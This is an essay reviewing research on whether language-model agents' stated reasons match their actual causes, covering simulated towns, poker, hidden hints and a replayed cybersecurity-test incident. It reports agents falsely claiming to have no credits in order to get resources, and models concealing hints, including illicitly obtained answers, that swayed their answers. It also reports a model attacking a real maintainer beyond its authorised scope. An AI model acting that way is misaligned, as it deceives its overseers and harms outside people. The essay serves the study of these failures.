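In these tests, an irrelevant change of setting was enough to make a model that knew a fact give a confident wrong answer. An agent's role description is also a setting and might have the same effect on its claims about the simulated world. Simhi and colleagues could identify the errors only because trivia questions have known answers. They did not study models' explanations of their own choices.

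### Why models guess, and whether they guess at reasons

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace hallucinations to how developers train and score models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the birthday is in autumn.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model's rate of errors depends on how well it can tell valid statements from false ones:

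err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In the formula, err is the share of the model's statements that are errors, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements the model misclassifies in a test where half are valid and half are errors. |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, |E| is the number that are errors, and δ is a calibration error that is small after pretraining. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |V|/|E| is almost zero. If the model cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones, it misclassifies about half, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it states will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude from a related result that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

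Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, since adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive in place. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

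The argument covers factual claims inside a stated reason, such as the date of a debt, but is harder to extend to the claim that the debt caused the refusal. The proof assumes that the training text contains only valid statements of the relevant kind, but that text is mostly people's explanations of their own choices and has no information about what causes this agent's decisions. A decision can also have several valid reasons. If two of five plausible reasons caused the decision, |V|/|E| would be 2/3. Since err_iiv can hardly exceed one half, the minimum error rate guaranteed by the formula would be at most about one third, even for a model with no knowledge of its own causes.

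The argument about scoring also depends on an answer key, which stated reasons seldom have. A grader who doesn't know what caused a decision can't award a point for naming the cause. The grader can still score a convincing explanation above "I don't know why I refused", which would encourage bluffing in much the same way. This is an analogy that Kalai and colleagues did not test. Some simulations, including Payne's nuclear wargame, don't give the agent a way to say that it doesn't know its reasons.

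### Checking claims against a ledger

The database behind a simulated world can serve as a ledger of who owns what, current prices, and every past sale, vote or theft. A researcher can check an agent's claim against the ledger as it stood when the agent made it.

The program can also use the ledger to block impossible actions, as Taillandier and colleagues recommend, but an agent can still claim that a blocked action succeeded. In one run of Emergence World, the simulated town built by Akkil and colleagues, the accounts stayed correct, but an agent called Genome announced "1 CC sent" to the other agents two seconds after its payment had failed for lack of funds.

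Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds for 15 days with ten agents in each. Four worlds used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. Agents need ComputeCredits (CC), the town's currency, to recharge their energy, and they die if it runs out. A common message was "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1". This gives a reason for the request, and the ledger shows whether the agent had no credits.

Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search all 70,489 logged actions for deception, then compared each flagged statement with the records.

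| World | Flagged | False claims of having no credits | Other false claims | Declared experiments | Not deception | No record to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the declared experiments, agents spread false claims to see how others would respond, as part of research they had announced within the simulation.

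Without the ledger, the results would have been misleading, because 14 of the 81 flagged statements were not deceptive. In one case, the classifier marked an agent's complaint as a fabrication, apparently because it sounded made up. The agent had said that another agent stole five credits and set fire to a building, and the records confirmed both.

Akkil and colleagues found nothing to check another 17 statements against. In one, an agent claimed, "I rewrote the ledger." They treat this claim as unverifiable because the supposed rewrite left no trace, but they also say that no tool in the town can alter the ledger. A checker that used the town's rules as well as its logs could therefore classify the claim as false.

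The table does not show how common false claims were. One message to five agents counts as five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Some false claims were probably missed, because the researchers checked only what Gemini had flagged, and Gemini saw at most 300 characters of detail for each action.

### Where a false claim comes from

Akkil and colleagues describe the false claims about credits as deception, while Taillandier and colleagues cite them in a discussion of hallucination. The ledger shows that a claim is false but not why the agent made it, so it cannot by itself distinguish deception from hallucination.

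The prompt at the start of each turn includes the agent's current balance, so an agent that claims to have nothing is usually contradicting text it has just received. In the Grok world, an agent called Mira held about 15 credits while announcing that its energy was at 0% and that it was dying. It kept this up for long enough that Akkil and colleagues could rule out an outdated prompt. That makes a lie more likely, but the model might also have ignored or misread the number. The logs include private diaries, so a researcher could check whether Mira also recorded a balance of zero where there was nobody to persuade. A researcher could also test the claim by replaying the scene with the other agents unable to send credits.

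Hallucination research already has terms for part of this distinction. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" if they contradict the training data or outside reality. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, although the word was in the question. Comparing an agent's false claim with both the prompt and the ledger can similarly show where the error arose. If the claim contradicts the prompt, the error arose while the model was writing. If it agrees with the prompt but not with the ledger, the likely source is an outdated memory, a bad summary or another agent's message. Farquhar and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind everything people call hallucination.

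The records can also disagree. In the mixed world, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent, Lux, as implemented, but Lux never appeared in the list of residents. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a letter of welcome. Akkil and colleagues count a claim about Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed. But an agent that gave Lux's arrival as its reason for writing the letter could have been relying on the town hall's record, so whether a checker finds that reason grounded depends on which record it consults.

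Taillandier and colleagues propose a way to measure how far such errors spread, but have no results yet. A researcher would run the simulation with and without corrupting a small share of the agents' memories, using the same random seeds, and measure how far the two runs diverge. If doubling the number of false memories more than doubled the divergence, the agents' interactions would be amplifying the errors. The same procedure could test a stated reason, since planting a false memory of low stock would show whether the shopkeeper's belief about stock affects its sales.

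### Explanations that a simulator can test

A researcher can see the limits of these tools by applying both to the same refusal. In each case below, the researcher samples the agent's reason ten times.

| The agent and its reasons | Semantic entropy | Ledger | Was the reason at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sacks remain. The agent always says "stock is low", and would refuse with forty. | 0 | true | no |
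| Four sacks remain. The agent always says "stock is low", and would sell with forty. | 0 | true | yes |
| Forty sacks remain, but its memory gives four. The agent always says "stock is low", and would sell if it knew the true number. | 0 | false | yes |
| The agent gives three different reasons, all true and all contributing to the refusal. | 1.03 | true | yes |

Both checks give the same results for the agent that refuses out of habit and the agent that refuses because stock is low. The only confabulated reason in the table passes both checks, while two of the three faithful ones fail a check. Together, the tools can establish that the facts are true and the explanation is stable, but neither tests whether the refusal follows from those facts or whether those facts caused it.

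MechSim comes closer to testing causes, although it explains what happens in a simulation, not why an agent made a choice. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026, *Simulate, Reason, Decide*) designed the system for scientific simulators, such as models of epidemics and supply chains. If an epidemic model predicts that closing schools will lower the peak of infections, the cause might be less contact between children, a general drop in travel, or the model's assumption about who meets whom.

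MechSim first turns the simulator into a graph, with variables as nodes and the mechanisms that connect them as edges. A language model then writes an explanation, which has to pass three checks. Each claim must follow a path that exists in the graph, and it must agree with the simulator's output and the scientific literature. Where possible, the system also reruns the simulator with a changed parameter or assumption:

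Sensitivity(φ) = E[y | φ = φ₂] − E[y | φ = φ₁]

Here φ is the parameter or assumption, φ₁ and φ₂ are two settings of it, and E[y] is the average outcome. If removing contact between children leaves the effect of school closures unchanged, an explanation based on that contact fails.

Yang and colleagues compared MechSim with three other methods, using three language models and three subject areas. Other language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and MechSim scored best or tied for best in 31 of 36 comparisons. Three of the five it lost were on faithfulness, the criterion that matters most here. The ratings are also weaker evidence than the reruns, because a language model may rate an explanation higher for being fluent, as human readers can.

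The graph is possible because a scientific simulator has readable equations or code. In a simulation with language model agents, the same approach could explain how refused sales raise the price of flour, but it would have nothing to trace inside the model that refused the sale. Rerunning the scene with a different stock doesn't require access to the model's internals.

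## Poker agents, whose reasoning can be checked step by step

In poker, two numbers and a simple rule are enough to recommend an action. This makes it easier to check whether a decision follows from the facts in its rationale than it is for a nuclear strike, where no agreed rule connects the two. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used the numbers and the rule to check the reasoning of three language models playing Texas Hold'em: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

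### Equity, pot odds and the reference action

In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase it). A player who faces no bet can also check (stay in without betting). The best remaining hand wins the pot, which contains all the chips bet so far.

Equity is the share of the pot that a player would win on average if nobody else folded. Wang's program estimates it by dealing the unseen cards at random 500 times. Pot odds express the price of staying in:

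pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. With no further betting, a player with an equity of 0.167 would break even by calling, and one with an equity of 0.42 would gain 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average.

The reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Exact optimal play is too hard to compute for a table of several players, so Wang chose a rule that is fixed and easy to reproduce. The rule is very aggressive. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are 0, so the rule, taken literally, is to raise with any equity above 0.05.

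### One decision in four lines

To make the reasoning checkable, Wang instructed the model to write four labelled lines before its action: its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The program read the action from a separate field. Wang could then check whether the decision followed from the numbers and the rule, and whether the action matched the decision.

In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and repeated the rule. Under that rule it should have raised, because its equity was above the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku instead wrote "call" on its decision line, explaining that a call was profitable but that its "marginal strength against multiple opponents" did not justify a raise. The numbers were plausible and Haiku's action matched its stated decision, so the only error was in the step from the numbers to the decision.

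### A gap that came from the parser

Haiku's action contradicted its decision line in 0.7% of cases. Wang also tried a cruder method, in which a program guessed Haiku's conclusion from phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" in the free text. By that measure, the mismatch rate was 26.4%.

| | Mismatch, free text | Responses the parser could read | Mismatch, decision line | Responses with a readable line |
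|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

The parser took the last matching phrase as the agent's decision, but poker reasoning usually mentions several moves. It would read "it's best to call, though against one opponent I should raise" as a decision to raise.

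The two Haiku figures probably come from different samples. Their margins of error are consistent with about 197 and 1,928 decisions, which suggests that one comes from a single seat in the main games and the other from the separate run with four labelled lines, so the prompt may explain some of the difference. The Flash-Lite comparison is cleaner because both figures are consistent with one seat's 441 decisions, and the rate still drops from 22.0% to 1.8%.

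So most of the apparent gap between conclusion and action came from the measuring tool. The low mismatch rates are a modest achievement, though, because the model writes the decision line just before the action in the same reply and only has to repeat a word from it.

Similar errors affect studies that classify reasons. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, and compared three ways of deciding whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the same search backed by a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 69.7%. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, the figures were 97.3% with the panel method and 53.9% with Sonnet. Sonnet had to judge whether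 the hint served as a reason for the answer, while the phrase search needed only a mention. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet.

Numbers are easier to check than prose, but many agents don't give any. *Poker Arena* (2026) compares an agent's stated equity with a computed value, converting words into numbers where necessary, with "marginal" counted as 0.50 and "weak" as 0.30. Its score for accurate beliefs also rewards terms such as "range" and "blocker", which a model can use without judging its hand correctly.

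### Where the reasoning went wrong

Wang ran the four-line prompt on Haiku for 150 hands. Of 2,032 decisions, 1,928 had readable lines, and 62.1% of those decisions matched the reference action. Of the 731 that did not match, Wang could sort 653 by cause. A 200-hand run with DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, produced 466 errors that could be sorted the same way.

| Source of the error | Haiku | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
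|---|---|---|
| Stated equity more than 0.15 from the computed value | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to plausible numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Equity close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied a rule in 11.3% of its readable decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%. DeepSeek often ended its turn before writing the lines, so 38% of its responses are missing, but Wang thinks the difference is too large for the missing responses to explain.

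Wang describes the breakdown as a check of internal consistency that doesn't depend on the reference rule being right. This is true of each comparison between a decision and the numbers above it, but the percentages do depend on the reference, because Wang counted misapplications only among decisions that disagreed with it. If a model broke the rule and still arrived at the reference action, Wang didn't count the error.

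In 99.5% of its 218 misapplications, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err in both directions. That argument is weaker if the rule nearly always requires a raise, since a player then has few chances to be too bold. The size of the margins is better evidence, because Haiku's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so the comparisons were not difficult.

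An experiment supports Wang's explanation that Haiku was hedging. Two seats received the usual four-line prompt, while two others were also told to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, and to raise "even with a weak-looking hand" if the numbers required it. Over 150 hands, the extra instructions cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% and increased agreement with the reference from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently apply the rule more often than it did by default. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

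DeepSeek may have been cautious at an earlier step, when it estimated its equity. When its stated equity was far off, the figure was too low about four times in five. Wang attributes DeepSeek's errors partly to noisy estimates, but noise alone would not make the estimates too low so often. An agent that underrates its hand can reach an overly cautious decision through valid reasoning, and checking only the inference would not reveal the error.

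### An unstated consideration, or a mistake?

Wang calls the rule in the third line the agent's "own" restated rule, but its exact wording came from the prompt. Haiku's remark about marginal strength may be closer to a reason of its own. The remark is sensible, and a good player might well have called. Pot odds show whether a call is worth its price, but the value of a raise also depends on how opponents respond, since a raise may drive out the weaker hands and leave only the stronger ones.

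Haiku's decision was invalid if the four lines are its whole reason, but it may have been sound if the remark about marginal strength is also part of the reason. No one can calculate how much strength is "marginal". A program can exactly check only the reason that the researcher wrote.

A similar problem affects another of Wang's results. In the main games, one seat received a rule about equity and pot odds but wasn't asked to show its reasoning. It agreed with the reference 54.6% of the time for Haiku and 49.3% for Flash-Lite, compared with 53.1% and 55.9% for seats given no rule. Wang concludes that supplying a rule doesn't reliably improve compliance with it. But this version of the rule let the agent "call or raise" whenever its equity exceeded the pot odds. An agent that called with an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 would have followed the rule and still been counted as wrong.

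Wang suspects that agents in social simulations may drift towards the same caution whatever personality they have, but did not test this. Poker lacks the persuasion and shared norms that such simulations try to reproduce.

### Knowing and doing

The knowing–doing gap is a model's failure to act on knowledge that it has or can state. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, which reasoned that a three and a ten were a weak hand and that folding was best, and then raised. GPT-4.1-mini also rated how well reasoning and action agreed in 20 reasoning traces from each of five models. On a scale from 0 to 2, the models' averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88.

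Wang places most of this gap in the step from reasoning to conclusion, before the decision. The two studies are hard to compare because a single rating from 0 to 2 doesn't show which step failed, and a model that rates traces can also misread them.

Lin and colleagues then trained a model to consult a poker solver, a program that calculates strong play, and to use the result in its reasoning. The model's explanations earned nearly perfect ratings. However, the recommended action came from the solver, and training rewarded the model for choosing it. The model's account of equity and opponents' likely hands could fit the action perfectly without being the reason the model chose it.

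In a simpler game, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma2 27B to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown rewards. The model had to calculate a score for each button, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried, and press the one with the highest score. It identified the right button in 87% of its rationales. When its calculation was correct, it pressed that button 21% of the time and the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time. The model had explicit instructions to act on the scores, so this mismatch is harder to excuse than Haiku's call.

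Newer and larger models also have trouble acting on the problems they identify. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed a company's stock through 26 simulated weeks with hidden problems, such as a congested port. All four named 84 to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Yet DeepSeek and Grok did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign. In one run, Claude identified the port blockage but placed no order because 104 units were already in transit, even though the blockage was holding them up.

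Deb and Krishnan also found that Claude's shelves ran empty in 34% of the weeks when it correctly named a problem, but in only 19% of the weeks when it missed the problem. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to fix, so an empty shelf after a correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the agent ignored what it knew.

An agent might also act on a belief that it doesn't report. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three fairly small models in five card, dice and board games. After each action, they asked the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden position, in a separate call that didn't show the action. The action was a best response to the stated belief about 39 to 53% of the time, compared with 36 to 38% by chance. As Kingston and colleagues note, this doesn't show whether the model ignored its stated belief or acted on a different, unstated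 one.

They also found that in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where good play required variation, the model made the same move whatever the state of the game. Such a model might cite its cards as the reason for a move, but it would have made the same move with different cards, just as the shopkeeper who cites low stock would refuse even with a full storeroom.

Some evidence suggests that models have information they don't report. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons. But pushing the activity towards a particular belief changed the model's actions only weakly, so the model may have the information but make little use of it when choosing an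 action.

### Formal checks of longer reasoning

Wang's check is simple because the rule compares two numbers. For longer arguments, researchers translate the text into formal logic and use a program to test whether each conclusion follows. *VeriCoT* (2025) does this for each step of a reasoning trace and flags steps that it cannot translate. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step before the model writes the next one and keeps a log of the results.

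In Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, the arguments are explanations of computer code. A language model turns each explanation into a list of formal claims, such as "this variable has no initial value at line 375". For an explanation to pass, two things should hold:

code ⇒ claims

claims ⇒ conclusion

Sistla and colleagues tested only whether the claims support the conclusion and left the comparison with the code to future work. In the shopkeeper example, this would be like checking that the refusal follows from low stock without counting the sacks.

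They first applied the method to 20 memory errors, with five explanations of each. Human reviewers accepted 88 of the 100 explanations, but the checker initially confirmed only 18 of those 88. The language model had often left out claims when translating the text. Combining five translations raised the number confirmed to 36, which covered 13 of the 20 errors. As with Wang's parser, much of the apparent failure came from converting prose into a form a program could read, but this checker returned "don't know" when it could not confirm an explanation.

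In a second test, an agent judged whether 20 pairs of programs were equivalent. It was wrong about eight pairs. The checker caught six of these mistakes but also rejected three correct answers. In one case, the agent assumed that the functions "has_value" and "IsEmpty" were exact opposites. The checker caught this mistake because it treats functions with different names as different, so it would have rejected the assumption even if it were true.

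Models can also write their own reasoning in a formal language. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model is prompted to write the premises, conclusion and rule of every step in the notation of Lean, a proof checker. These labelled fields resemble Wang's four lines and, according to the paper, make the model's decision process transparent. However, the model reasons freely first and writes the formal steps afterwards. A correct proof shows that the answer follows from the premises, but the model may have found the answer in another way.

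Writing a reason before a decision doesn't show that the reason influenced it either. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted a model's reasoning at many points as it moved through a grid and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. Where the text later stated a choice, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. Haiku's equity line could likewise be accurate, come before the decision and support it, yet have no influence on it. Testing this would require changing the number in that line and letting Haiku continue from there.

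## Hidden hints and a replayed incident, which reveal unstated causes

A researcher can change the situation, as with the invented shopkeeper's stock, instead of changing a number in Haiku's reasoning. If the choice changes too, the researcher can then check whether the stated reason mentions the changed feature. If it doesn't, the reason leaves out something that influenced the choice.

### Planting a hint

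In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this test to reasoning traces. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and added a feature that should not have affected the answers. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks.

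In one test, the model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Normally it explained that Rooney is a footballer and that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box. After a series of examples whose answer was always (A), it chose (A), "implausible", and explained that "the eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed such a hint, and only one mentioned the hint.

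Those models wrote short explanations on request. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test with models trained to reason at length. Some of its six kinds of hint were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. Others offered the model something it shouldn't use, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. They counted how many of the reasoning traces in those cases acknowledged the hint, and corrected for answers that would have switched by chance.

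Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that a model shouldn't use, the figures were 20% and 29%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Claude's traces were longer when it left the hint out, at roughly 2,000 tokens compared with 1,400 when it acknowledged the hint, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in six artificial settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full reward. The models learned to give that answer on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned the hint, so a reader of the traces would have missed the main influence on nearly every answer.

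Results from 2026 suggest that newer models acknowledge hints more often, though still not reliably. In Young's study, more than two-thirds of the traces acknowledged the hint, whichever of the three detection methods was used. That result isn't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because the models, questions and judges differed. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that language models do not always put everything they are thinking into their reasoning traces, and cited evaluations of its Claude Mythos 5 model as evidence.

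### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might explain itself better when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses ordinary questions, each asked in two opposite forms, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Unless X and Y are equal, exactly one answer should be yes.

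Models sometimes answered yes to both questions in a pair, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. In some pairs, they changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving a different date for the same event. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 7%, DeepSeek R1 in 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on in 0.04%.

The models tended to lean the same way, towards yes or towards no, on all questions with similar wording. If they had contradicted themselves only because they were unsure of a date, their errors would have been random, and yes–yes and no–no pairs would have been about equally common. This suggests that the form of the question biased the answer towards yes or no, and that the model found facts to support it.

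The same Claude model that acknowledged only a quarter of planted hints almost never contradicted itself in this way. The two results are compatible, because the reversed questions can only expose influences that favour the same answer in both orders. A model that always favoured the more famous of two cities would answer both questions consistently and pass, whatever reason it gave.

### Does a missing hint make a reason false?

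A stated reason can't list everything that affected a choice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps didn't mention it. For example, a professor's remark might make a model look harder for arguments in favour of option B. If those arguments determine its answer, the trace can report them correctly while leaving out the remark.

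A hint may also be too simple to need any reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the hints complex enough that a model had to reason to use them. The traces then nearly always showed the model working with the hint. So a model that uses an easy hint without mentioning it couldn't necessarily hide a long calculation.

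These are good arguments against treating every unmentioned hint as a deception, but they do not make the stated reasons reliable. The hint experiments count only answers that changed, so the hint decided most of those answers, however trivial it looks. The explanation about golf was false as well as incomplete. It justified the answer with an incorrect fact, even though the model had the correct one available when the examples were in a different order. Someone who reads a stated reason to learn what would have changed the decision needs to know about the hint, even if the model didn't need to reason about it.

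### Two ways to score an explanation

Hint experiments test for one cause that the researcher chose in advance. Two other measures compare explanations with a model's behaviour across many changes.

The first is counterfactual simulatability, or how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's choice in a changed case. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed it in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions. In tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explanations often led to wrong predictions, and more plausible explanations did not lead to better ones.

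Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed the second measure in *Walk the Talk?*. They use a language model to identify the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or a job applicant's gender, and to write versions of the question that each change one concept. They then estimate how much each change affects the answers and how often the explanations cite that concept as a reason. The score is the correlation between the two, so it is high if explanations tend to cite the concepts with large effects and leave out the ones with small effects.

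The invented shopkeeper illustrates both measures. In the original scene, there are four sacks of flour, the buyer is a stranger, "refuse" is the first option listed, and it is raining. The agent refuses in 90 of 100 runs and usually writes "stock is low". A researcher then changes one feature at a time. The reader sees only "stock is low" and predicts what the agent will do.

| Change | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect | Reasons that cite the feature | Reader predicts | Reader is right |
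|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty sacks | 70 | 0.20 | 95% | sale | 30% |
| A regular customer | 30 | 0.60 | 20% | refusal | 30% |
| "Refuse" is last in the list | 50 | 0.40 | 0% | refusal | 50% |
| Dry weather | 90 | 0 | 5% | refusal | 90% |

The effect is the drop in the share of refusals, so for forty sacks it is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. (Matton and colleagues use a more elaborate statistical model.) The correlation between the effects and how often the reasons mention each feature is about −0.15, so the citation rates give almost no idea which features matter. Low stock influences the agent, but the buyer's identity has three times the effect and appears in only a fifth of the reasons.

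The reader is right 50% of the time on average, while someone who hadn't read the reason and always predicted a refusal would be right 60% of the time, so the reason made the reader's predictions worse. Without this comparison, a high score can also be misleading. A reader who knows the shop's rule about regular customers would predict a sale in the second row and be right 70% of the time, but this success would come from the rule and not from the agent's explanation.

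The correlation depends on which concepts the researcher includes, and a list of what is in the scene could easily omit the order of the options. The correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of the citation rates, so an agent that cited every feature half as often would get the same score. Simulatability depends on the reader's ability and on which changed cases the researcher chooses.

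Matton and colleagues applied their measure to questions designed to reveal social bias and found explanations that hid the influence of a person's identity on the answer. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

### Training models to be predictable

If a reader's predictions can measure an explanation, they can also be used to train a model. The method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model for writing a trace from which a second model can predict the first model's answer to a changed question.

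The training worked well for planted cues. Afterwards, a monitor that read the traces was 35 percentage points more accurate at predicting how the model would respond to such cues, but only 2 points more accurate for general changes to a question. Larger models did not write more faithful traces before training, but they gained more from it. The improvement did not carry over from cues that favour an answer to cues that argue against one.

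That last result suggests that the models learned to report a particular kind of influence without becoming much better at describing their choices in general. The reward could also raise the score by making a model act more as its trace implies, without improving its ability to report on itself. This would still be useful for a simulation, because the agent's stated reasons would better predict its behaviour, but it would not show that an untrained agent's reasons had been correct.

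### An agent that called its targets simulated

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate a model's stated reason in a case with higher stakes than multiple-choice hints. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to find hidden data in a simulated network as a security exercise, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

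In the most serious run, the model attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described its targets as "personas", so an obvious explanation is that it attacked because it thought they were part of the exercise. When the incident became public in August, the researchers were not yet sure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

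Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run. When an agent on a long task fills the space available for its text, the program replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before a harmful step and replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the agent was on the public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the people were outside the authorised scope, and that an attack would affect real people. Another model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

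The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and let each one continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they stopped at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. After about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour didn't change, though, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers counted preparing for a harmful action as continuing, as well as attempting or completing one.

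The model did respond to its summary when the researchers added a section that repeated that the people were real and ordered it not to attack them. Only 3 of 25 replays then continued the attack. The direct order greatly reduced the attack rate, although information that the target was a real person had no measurable effect. However, the clarified summary still contained most of the attack plan, including a list of next steps, which may have weakened the effect of the facts.

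Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear for only three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

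### Reasons that run against the evidence

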